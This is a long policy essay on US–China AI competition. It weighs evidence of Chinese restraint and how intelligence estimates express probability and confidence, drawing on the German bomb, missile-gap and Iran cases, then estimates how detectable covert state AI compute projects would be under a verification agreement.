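Neither Moonshot's caution nor Liang Wenfeng's ambition represents Beijing's position. Founders may want scientific glory or a huge market. The Party also wants growth, social stability and independence from foreign suppliers, and its leaders may sacrifice a company's progress to get them, as they did when they refused American chips that Chinese developers wanted.

The companies depend on the state for licences and, in some cases, money. State-led funds have invested in Z.ai, for example. The state, in turn, relies on the companies for nearly all the talent that a crash program would require. A meeting with the top leadership is weak evidence that the two have joined forces. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025, but Jack Ma of Alibaba had also been a premier's favourite before regulators cracked down on his business.

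What founders say and publish indicates what Chinese laboratories are trying to build, while government budgets and chip allocations indicate how much help they will get from the state. A claim that China is holding back needs both kinds of evidence. The threat remains if the state is indifferent but DeepSeek is close to automating AI research, because the government could take over the project once it succeeds. It also remains if every founder is cautious but the army has started its own program.

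### How long an intention lasts

A government can reverse a policy much faster than it can build a chip factory. Xi defended China's strict "zero-Covid" policy at the Party congress in October 2022, and by early December his government had abandoned most of it.

Evidence of restraint therefore goes out of date faster than evidence of a shortage. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that China is holding back, and thinks there is a 3 percent chance each month that it will stop doing so for good. Without fresh evidence, the analyst should be only 62 percent sure after a year. The ChinaTalk debate and The Wire China's article both describe 2025, before Kimi K3 and before Chinese companies talked openly about models that train themselves, so they should count for less now than when they appeared.

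The more physical capacity a rival has, the more often an observer needs to check its intentions, because the rival could act sooner on a change of mind. China already has enough chips to begin a large training run within weeks of a new order from Xi, whereas if it had few chips, the order would take a long time to produce results.

### How Beijing reads Washington

Chinese analysts face the same problem in judging the United States, and American statements give them reasons for concern. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Mei Yang (2026), however, argues in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* that the United States is turning AI into a national project for strategic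 competition. In *从技术变革到全球治理*, Zhou Li (2026) sees signs of growing state control in the $500 billion Stargate data-centre plan and in discussions about giving a government-designated vehicle a stake of about 5 percent in leading AI companies.

An American might object that most of this is rhetoric or ordinary business, but Chinese officials could say the same about *Qiushi* and Alibaba. Trump's position is hard to interpret even for English speakers. Before meeting Xi in September, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). He could have meant freezing the technology, preserving the American lead or refusing to negotiate. On 20 November he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's short record of their meeting adds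 little detail.

To Beijing, American companies' promises look just as easy to make. On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed a voluntary safety commitment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A Chinese reader could call it a show for regulators. Anthropic's six-week delay was a bigger sacrifice, but the same reader could say that a company so far ahead can easily wait, and that it is presenting this advantage as a virtue.

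Americans who dismiss Chinese speeches about restraint because a racing country could make them too should expect Beijing to dismiss American speeches for the same reason. To convince China that the United States was slowing down, Washington would have to offer something a racing country would be reluctant to give, such as letting Chinese inspectors confirm that a large computing cluster had stopped training new models.

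## Using intelligence assessments

Governments can collect evidence about a rival that nobody else can get, by intercepting messages, photographing sites from orbit and recruiting people inside foreign programs. The public usually sees only a few sentences, which give an agency's judgement but leave out most of the evidence. Anyone who uses those sentences to argue for or against racing needs to know how analysts write them. It also helps to know what happened in the past when analysts reported that a feared weapons program was smaller than people had thought.

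### How analysts build and word a judgement

The most authoritative American assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). A senior analyst at the National Intelligence Council, which serves the Director of National Intelligence, sets the questions and oversees the drafting. Specialists from the intelligence agencies then review the draft together, and the heads of the agencies approve it. An agency that disagrees can record its dissent, often in a footnote.

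Analysts also have to judge their sources. The 2002 estimate on Iraq expressed high confidence in claims about weapons that turned out not to exist, and the rules became stricter afterwards. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007) explains that the heads of the main collecting agencies must now submit formal assessments of the strengths, weaknesses and credibility of the sources behind an estimate's critical judgements.

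Estimates contain two kinds of qualification that readers often confuse. *Likelihood* is how probable analysts think something is, while *confidence* is how good they think their basis for the judgement is. The National Intelligence Council's explanatory note says that high confidence generally reflects high-quality information or a question that allows a solid answer, but that such a judgement is still not a fact and may be wrong.

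Confidence in an estimate is separate from the probability it gives, so "high confidence" does not mean "90 percent". Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair can say with high confidence that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Someone who has heard a rumour that the coin is weighted might put the chance at 80 percent, with low confidence.

People also interpret words for likelihood differently. In a 1951 estimate, American analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, meant a chance of about 65 percent, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. American analysts now follow a published scale, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent.

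A decision about racing depends on both the probability analysts assign and their confidence in it. Suppose analysts think there is a 15 percent chance that China's program is still a threat, and that racing is worthwhile only above 20 percent. If their confidence is high, the plausible range might be 10 to 18 percent, and the United States should slow down. If their confidence is low, the range might be 5 to 45 percent, and the answer depends on who bears the burden of proof. An agency that publishes only "we judge with moderate confidence that China has stalled" doesn't give readers enough information to tell these cases apart.

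Intelligence judgements have been more accurate than the famous failures suggest. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts' probabilities closely matched how often the events happened, and their main fault was expressing too little certainty. But Mandel and Barnes could check only forecasts whose outcomes became known, and a weapons program may stay secret for decades.

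An estimate also may not cover what China would do if American companies slowed down, which is the question that matters most for racing. The Congressional Research Service (2008) explains that estimates can indicate the likely effects of a policy, but that analysts do not usually take account of the details of planned American initiatives. An ordinary estimate of China's AI program would therefore describe what China will probably do if American companies continue as they are, unless someone asked specifically about a slowdown.

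### Why people feared a German atomic bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable when it began. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and the German army had a uranium research program by August 1939. Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, worked on it. Germany was also accumulating heavy water, which slows the particles that split uranium. The New York Review of Books notes that nobody could think of any use for heavy water except producing a chain reaction in uranium. Many scientists thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014).

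Until he had positive knowledge to the contrary, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with all of German industry behind them. "Any other assumption would have been unsound and dangerous," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

Groves's assumption was wrong. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had concluded before the end of 1942 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail. They continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial effort.

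Britain had some early evidence that Germany was not close to an atomic bomb. An informant at the Norwegian plant that made heavy water reported that by the summer of 1942 the plant was shipping it to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) treats this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental, and suggests that sharing the information could have prevented the atomic age. A newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists (1994) also says that British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They made little effort to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear.

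The shipments were weaker evidence than Military History Now suggests. They showed that the heavy-water work was small, but there were other routes to a bomb. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a chain reaction using graphite instead of heavy water. The Germans had given up on graphite because the physicist Walther Bothe had tested an impure sample, but an observer counting barrels in Norway could not have known about his mistake. Germany might also have been separating uranium-235, the rare form that fuelled the Hiroshima bomb. Separating it requires no heavy water.

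### What the Alsos mission found

American secrecy about the bomb made the German program harder to investigate. The Manhattan Project could not tell ordinary military intelligence officers anything about atomic energy, so those officers would not have understood what they found. In the autumn of 1943 the project set up its own intelligence unit, the Alsos mission, to follow the Allied armies through Europe. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, was a Dutch-American physicist who knew many of the German scientists. He had not worked on the American bomb, so he could not reveal its secrets if captured.

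The early evidence was encouraging but thin. Two Italian physicists told the mission that a German bomb would take at least ten years, but they had not worked for the Germans and were guessing. In Paris in August 1944, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie said the Germans had made little progress. He had better grounds for his opinion because German scientists had used his laboratory, but some of his questioners did not fully trust him.

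In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several leading scientists at the university. The scientists refused to talk, but they had left behind their papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg. According to Goudsmit's account, quoted by HistoryNet, the papers showed that "Germany had no atom bomb" and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. Goudsmit was struck by how small the program was. The Germans had not begun to separate uranium-235, and their experimental reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, which put them about where the Americans had been in 1940.

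These papers were much better evidence than the interviews, because the scientists had written them for one another and described their actual difficulties. Goudsmit had no doubt about what the papers meant. Groves was convinced by early December, according to a reply by his biographer Stan Norris to an article by the historian Alex Wellerstein.

Even so, the search went on for another five months. In 1940 the German army had seized about 1,200 tons of uranium ore in Belgium, and nobody on the Allied side knew where it was. Any route to a bomb would need uranium. If the ore was half uranium by weight, it contained about four tons of uranium-235, enough for dozens of bombs if Germany could separate it. The Strasbourg papers indicated that Germany could not, but they did not rule out another group that the Strasbourg scientists had never heard of.

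In April 1945 an Alsos team found about 1,100 tons of ore in a salt mine near Stassfurt. Groves wrote to General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, that while the ore was hidden "we could not be sure" that Germany was not preparing to use atomic weapons. He thought its capture would "remove definitely any possibility" of a German bomb in that war. If Norris is right, Groves had believed this since December but was not willing to certify it to his superior until April, apparently because he wanted something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

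Groves kept looking partly because of doubt about Germany, but by February 1945 the mission was also trying to keep German materials and scientists out of Soviet hands. In March, 612 American bombers destroyed a uranium plant north of Berlin because the Soviet army was going to reach it first. The continued search is therefore poor evidence of how seriously Groves still took the German threat.

### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

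The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, describes a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

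Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany, and he gathered from conversations with them why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

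Historians have found Rotblat's departure less simple than he described. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, that the project pushed him out. French scientists who had worked for the Allies in Canada wanted to visit Joliot-Curie, a known Communist, which had caused a quarrel between Groves and the British. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could calm matters by removing its non-British members, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. His wife was also trapped in Poland. Martin Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his account. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, "but no less noble". Chadwick also saw advantages in having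 Rotblat back at Liverpool, where he helped to revive nuclear physics.

The news about Germany probably did matter to Rotblat. Groves's remark shocked him, but he stayed for another eight months, then asked to leave a few days after Chadwick told him about an intelligence report that the Germans were not working on a bomb. In a 1998 interview, which another reader quoted in reply to Wellerstein, Rotblat explained that he had stayed because he thought the Germans might find a shortcut. His essay doesn't establish whether he would have left if Chadwick had wanted him to stay.

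The project continued at full speed. Its leaders tested a bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan in August. Their aim had been shifting for some time. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that the fear of German atomic bombs was already fading in 1943. Nobody had agreed in advance what would happen if Germany dropped out of the race, and the people who first learned that it had were those with reasons to continue. According to Norris, Groves tried to limit how many scientists found out, so that they would keep working.

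### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American analysts had to estimate how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union had, but they could not see most of the places where it might put them. In a June 1961 annex, the CIA (1961) explained that it could estimate the number of Soviet bombers from good information about factories and air units, but relied much more on indirect evidence for missiles, including what it knew of Soviet military thinking. In effect, analysts were estimating how many missiles the Soviets could build and would want.

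The agencies filled the gaps differently, as the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to fire | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

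The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This does not prove bad faith, because the evidence was weak enough for each service to believe the figures that suited it.

Further study of the same evidence had not settled the matter. In the 1960 estimate, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, analysts reported that they had extensively re-examined all their evidence on Soviet missile production and deployment. They needed new evidence, which began to arrive that August, when the United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite.

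The photographs let analysts learn what launch sites looked like at the Soviet test ranges and search for the same layout elsewhere, which had been impossible before. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the September estimate known as NIE 11-8/1-61, reports that analysts had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places they had never suspected. Many places they had suspected turned out to contain none. They believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs.

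The analysts also explained how they reached their figures. The low end of the 1961 range assumed a few launchers at the test range and one operational complex. The high end allowed for a few complexes that the satellites might have missed. For mid-1963, they added the sites that could be finished by then. Adding 12 complexes of eight launchers to the 1961 high of 25 gives 121, close to their high figure of 125. Adding eight complexes to the 1961 low of 10 gives 74, close to their low figure of 75. A reader who thought the analysts had missed more sites could change the number of complexes and recalculate the total.

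The Air Force still dissented. It argued that the first Soviet ICBM had been available early and had performed well, so the Soviets must have deployed "substantial" numbers. Its new figure for mid-1961 was a quarter of its old one and matched the Army and Navy's figure from a year earlier. Even the low end of the national estimate was probably too high, since the Soviets seem to have had only about four missiles in the field.

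The analysts thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and to wait for a better design. They expected the force to start growing again in late 1962 and believed Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers, so the small force was not evidence of restraint. They also thought they would detect the construction needed for a much faster build-up. Their finding of weakness therefore applied only for a limited time, and they knew what evidence would overturn it sooner. The forecast was good, since later counts put the Soviet force in 1963 at roughly 100 launchers.

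The Soviet missile threat to the United States was far smaller than Americans had feared, but the estimate was less reassuring for Europe. The same photographs supported the existing figure of 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within reach of NATO countries, so the threat there was about as large as Europeans had feared.

American policy changed much less than the estimate did. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States was well ahead, but the missile build-up continued. Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, had wanted 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs, according to Gresham, a popular historian. The government built 1,000, still about ten times the Soviet ICBM force of 1963.

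Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, admitted in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed so large a nuclear arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He had prepared for a build-up that the Soviets could have carried out but had not yet begun. Within a few years, American forecasters made the opposite mistake and mostly underestimated the build-up once it began, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974. By about the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

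### Iran and the word "program"

Intelligence agencies can make major revisions even to judgements they hold with high confidence. In 2005 American agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). In December 2007 they published a new estimate, judging, again with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in autumn 2003 (World Politics Review, *NIE on Iran’s Nuclear Weapons*). If the new judgement was right, Iran had stopped its weapons work two years before the agencies declared it determined to build a weapon.

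The estimate was more cautious than its opening suggested.

| Judgement in 2007 | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iran halted its weapons program in autumn 2003 | High |
| The halt covered the entire program | Only moderate, for the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council |
| Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping the option open | Moderate to high |
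| Iran could eventually build weapons if it decided to | High |

The analysts said they did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. They attributed the halt mainly to international pressure after Iran's secret nuclear work was exposed, so they did not conclude that Iran had lost interest.

A footnote to the first judgement defined "nuclear weapons program" as designing and building a weapon, together with any secret work on converting and enriching uranium. The definition excluded the conversion and enrichment that Iran had declared to inspectors as civilian. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the same machines can make fuel for a power station or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. Iran could therefore halt its "program" and still make progress on producing bomb material, which is usually the slowest part of building a first weapon.

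Few people noticed the footnote. The CIA's later case study, *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, describes how the uproar over the "eye-popping" first clause drew attention away from the rest. The UN Security Council had already imposed sanctions over Iran's enrichment, and the halt did little to reduce that concern. In *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2008) argued that the estimate had set back American efforts to stop Iran. He objected that the published summary left out the evidence, so outsiders could not tell what had changed the agencies' minds. Others welcomed an estimate that went against the administration's expectations. The Federation of American Scientists contrasted it with the Iraq estimates, which had notoriously failed to do so.

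The estimate made war harder to justify. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he could not have explained attacking a country whose weapons program his own agencies considered inactive. The Security Council still added sanctions in March 2008.

Later evidence has mostly supported the main judgement. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. It found some further work after that but no credible sign of any after 2009. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The files showed that the earlier effort had been more ambitious than outsiders knew, with plans for five warheads. They also showed that officials had discussed continuing some of the research under other names, which supports the Energy Department's doubt that everything had stopped. In March 2025 American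 agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader had not reauthorised the program he suspended in 2003. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites three months later.

One of the minor judgements has held up less well. The Acronym Institute reproduces the analysts' view that Iran's secret enrichment work probably stopped in 2003 and had probably not restarted by mid-2007. In 2009 Iran admitted building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. It told the IAEA that it had chosen the site for enrichment in the second half of 2007, but satellite images showed that construction had resumed there in 2006. If that construction was already meant for enrichment, part of the "program", as the footnote defined it, was active when the analysts wrote.

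### What agencies have said about China's AI

American agencies have published nothing about China's AI as specific as the Iran estimate. Their best-known public statement is in the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025. They wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought the Chinese military probably planned to use language models for deception and fake news.

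"Almost certainly" here refers to whether a strategy exists, not whether it will succeed. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so analysts hardly needed secret sources to conclude that it had a strategy. Influence is also a poor proxy for the capability that makes a rival's victory frightening. A country could become the most influential AI power by selling cheap, useful models around the world, without coming close to building AI that can take over AI research.

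The agencies' most prominent accusation in 2026 was about distillation. It suggests that Chinese companies depend to some extent on American models, but the agencies did not estimate how fast those companies would advance without them.

Public statements of this kind contain little about a stall or about restraint because officials write threat assessments to describe threats. The Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning in April 2026, and agencies are equally unlikely to use a warning to announce that a rival has fallen behind. If agencies would publish much the same warnings whether or not China had stalled, their silence about a stall is not evidence against one, nor is it evidence that they have secretly found one.

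Congress could pass a law requiring the intelligence agencies to publish an unclassified summary of their judgements on Chinese AI. The deputy director of national intelligence said that the agencies had released their 2007 judgements on Iran because their understanding had changed, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that Congress had already ordered an unclassified summary by law. The AI summary could address separately what Chinese laboratories can do, whether the state is concentrating chips and researchers, and how China would respond to an American slowdown. For each answer, the agencies could give a probability, their confidence and any dissents. They could also say how much of the relevant territory they had covered, as they did in September 1961.

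### Whether AI is harder to assess than missiles

In all three historical cases, the rival changed course years before foreign analysts knew.

| Program | Rival's decision | American analysts learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | 1942 | Late 1944 | About 2 years |
| Soviet ICBMs | About 1958 | September 1961 | About 3 years |
| Iranian weapons work | Autumn 2003 | 2007 | Almost 4 years |

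Three cases in which a program proved smaller than feared do not establish a typical delay, and Britain may have understood the German position sooner. Still, the American lead in AI is a matter of months. If agencies took two years to discover that China had stopped racing, American companies would have taken needless risks throughout. If the agencies took even one year to discover that China had started again, the lead might already be gone.

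AI is harder to assess than missiles. A Soviet launch complex had a recognisable layout, and the Soviets had to test their missiles in flight, where others could track them. A data centre looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Missiles can also be counted, whereas there is no agreed test for whether an AI system could take over AI research. Because models are so easy to copy, finding one copy does not show where the others are, and there is no single stock, like the Belgian ore, whose capture would settle the question.

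Other features make AI easier to assess. Anyone can download China's open-weight models, and testers had measured Kimi K3's hacking skill within a week. Americans could not buy Soviet missiles to test. Chinese companies need customers and researchers, so they advertise their models, publish papers and describe their ambitions. Some Chinese researchers blog about their difficulties, whereas Goudsmit could not read German scientists' accounts of theirs until an army had captured Strasbourg.

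Analysts can use this material well only if they know what an advanced project looks like. Military intelligence could not help investigate the German bomb project until people with scientific training joined, and satellite analysts needed the Soviet test ranges as a guide. For AI, the best guide is probably inside American companies, which know how many chips their automated research uses and what signs come before a jump in ability. Without this knowledge, agencies might photograph the right Chinese data centre and not recognise what it was being used for.

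Intelligence agencies would also have to define their terms as carefully as the footnote on Iran did, and put the definition where people would read it. Suppose they announced that China had "halted its superintelligence program". If "program" meant a secret state project, the announcement could be true while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai continued to train stronger models in the open. Like Iran's declared enrichment, their commercial work would be legal, useful for ordinary purposes and probably the slowest part of the process, and the government could take it over if it later changed its mind.

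## Allowing for secrecy and deception

A state that wanted to build advanced AI in secret would try to hide the evidence from intelligence agencies, so they might find nothing even if a project existed. An unsuccessful search for a *covert project*, meaning AI development that a state hides from other states, should still lower suspicion. The amount depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that observers would have noticed a project of a given size if it existed.

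### What silence proves

Let *q* be the probability, before a search, that a covert project exists, and let *d* be the detection probability. If the search finds nothing, and if it never raises false alarms, the probability falls to

*q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *qd*).

Suppose *q* is 20 percent. Of 1,000 situations like this one, 200 would contain a covert project and 800 would not. If *d* is 80 percent, searches would find 160 of the 200 projects and miss 40. They would find nothing in 840 situations, and 40 of those, about 5 percent, would still contain a project. If *d* is 30 percent, searches would miss 140 projects and find nothing in 940 situations, so the probability of a project when a search finds nothing would be about 15 percent.

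| Probability before the search | After silence, if *d* = 30% | After silence, if *d* = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% |

Someone might initially put the chance of a covert project at 50 percent and be willing to race only if it were above 20 percent. Whether a search that finds nothing should change that person's mind depends on how good the search was.

Real searches do raise false alarms. If *q* is 20 percent and a search wrongly reports a project 10 percent of the time when there is none, an alarm raises the probability of a project to 67 percent when *d* is 80 percent. When *d* is 30 percent, an alarm raises it only to 43 percent, so the alarm is more likely to be false than true.

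Repeating a search adds less than it seems to, because the second search can fail for the same reason as the first. Two searches that each have a 30 percent chance of finding a project have a 51 percent chance together only if their failures are independent. For example, if satellite images do not distinguish a data centre from a warehouse, a second pass will also fail to identify the project.

### Which sites outsiders can find

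The value of *d* depends heavily on the site's size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares what an observer could see at sites of different sizes. The last column of the table gives the time each site would need for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations if its chips reached 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations than that to train.

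| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for so small a building | 9–10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years |

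Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If a state hides its sites, outsiders cannot rule out ones of 10,000 to 100,000, though a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. A hidden site near the bottom of that range could match the training run of a typical 2026 Claude model in less than a year, if its engineers had Anthropic's methods.

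The physical argument for a limit near 10,000 is good. A site of that size gives off about 10 megawatts of heat from a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so an array of towers on a small building stands out.

The evidence for the limit is much weaker, as it comes from one open study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the true limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Four misses are also too few to show that the program can't detect small sites, because a program that detects half of all small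 sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they relied on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Other evidence suggests that the limit is too optimistic, because finding a data centre in a large country is harder than recognising one in a picture. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some American data centres will be too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. That 100-megawatt threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to succeed, and the warning concerns a country where researchers can read building permits and local newspapers.

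Sales records put a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips, and a buyer on the list may have passed its chips to smugglers.

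IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without another country's help. An agency could test these methods by asking analysts to find American data centres whose locations it knows but has not told them. If they found six out of ten sites of a certain size, 60 percent would be a reasonable upper estimate of *d* for a Chinese site of that size, since China would be trying to hide it. Nobody has published the results of such a test, so any value of *d* for a covert Chinese project is a guess.

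### How much China could hide

In 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated how much computing power China could hide if it accepted Plan A, the group's proposed agreement on audited data centres, and intended to cheat. The group is 80 percent confident that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

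The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it competently, and that the United States carries out its side of Plan A competently. The evidence also has to be unambiguous, so American officials might strongly suspect a smaller diversion.

The AI Futures Project's figure is for how much China could hide from a demanding system of checks, which does not yet exist. Today China could keep a far larger project secret, because without an agreement it has no duty to declare its chips and American inspectors have no right to count them.

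A small percentage can still be a large number of chips. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the range comes to 20,000 to 280,000. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out Plan A, the world has about 200 million by the start of 2029, which would make the range 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000.

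The disappearance of 280,000 chips would not show up in estimates of China's total stock, because ChinaTalk's range for that stock spans 3 million chips.

Members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they remain substantially uncertain. They think the United States would very likely notice a project of 500,000 chips eventually, but they are more confident that better verification technology would expose it by 2040. They would worry much more about covert projects if the agreement began after AI could automate programming.

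*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by a writer who contributed to the plan, presents the estimate more confidently, describing the two countries as able to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. That matches the pessimistic end of the range, but an 80 percent range normally leaves about a 10 percent chance that they would miss even more chips.

### Could so small a project threaten the leader?

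A covert project with 1 percent of the world's chips is unlikely to overtake companies that are running most of the rest at full speed. It becomes more dangerous when those companies stop, because it can then catch up while they are no longer advancing. Covert projects therefore matter more to a government considering a slowdown than to one that has decided to race.

*Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The main reason is a shortage of computing power. In the scenario, open AI research uses about 100 million H100-equivalents, 200 times as many as the covert project has.

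Better methods would shorten that decade. Suppose the feared capability needs all 100 million chips with the methods of 2029. By the formula used earlier for China's whole stock, the covert project's 500,000 chips would be enough after ln(200)/ln(*g*) years, where *g* is the yearly gain from better methods. With Nesov's rough guess of 3 for *g*, that takes 4.8 years. For the wait to exceed ten years, *g* must be below about 1.7. The AI Futures Project used a more detailed model, but this simple one shows that the length of the wait depends heavily on holding back better methods as well as counting chips.

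Plan A would make research public, so a covert project could use whatever the open laboratories discovered. The group therefore proposes that those laboratories progress mainly by adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy, and that research into better methods be limited. That limit would be hard to enforce, because such research needs much less equipment than training a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Nobody can reliably find every group of eight chips. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would still need more chips to learn which ideas were worth using.

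Readers of *AI 2040* disagreed about how likely a breakthrough is. One expected researchers to discover a method so efficient that modest hardware could run superhuman AI. Another thought that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large scale, which would make such a discovery less likely. Another participant pointed out that if it did happen, both governments could secretly break the agreement without either knowing about the other. Better satellite photography would not help detect these violations.

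A covert project could also do harm without overtaking anyone, as GLM-5.3's hacking ability shows. But China's public models pose most of the same dangers, and racing to build stronger American models would not remove those dangers.

The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10 percent chance of winning, and therefore that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of its blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing and cheating even if the covert project failed. That goal would be a reason to sign, but once China had signed, it would get the American slowdown by complying and would have little reason to cheat. Cheating would add a small chance of victory and a larger chance of exposure, after which the Americans would resume work. A government that valued victory highly enough might still cheat.

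### What an agreement would add

An agreement could raise *d* by letting inspectors into buildings that satellites can image only from above. It could also make any undeclared cluster a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what it was computing.

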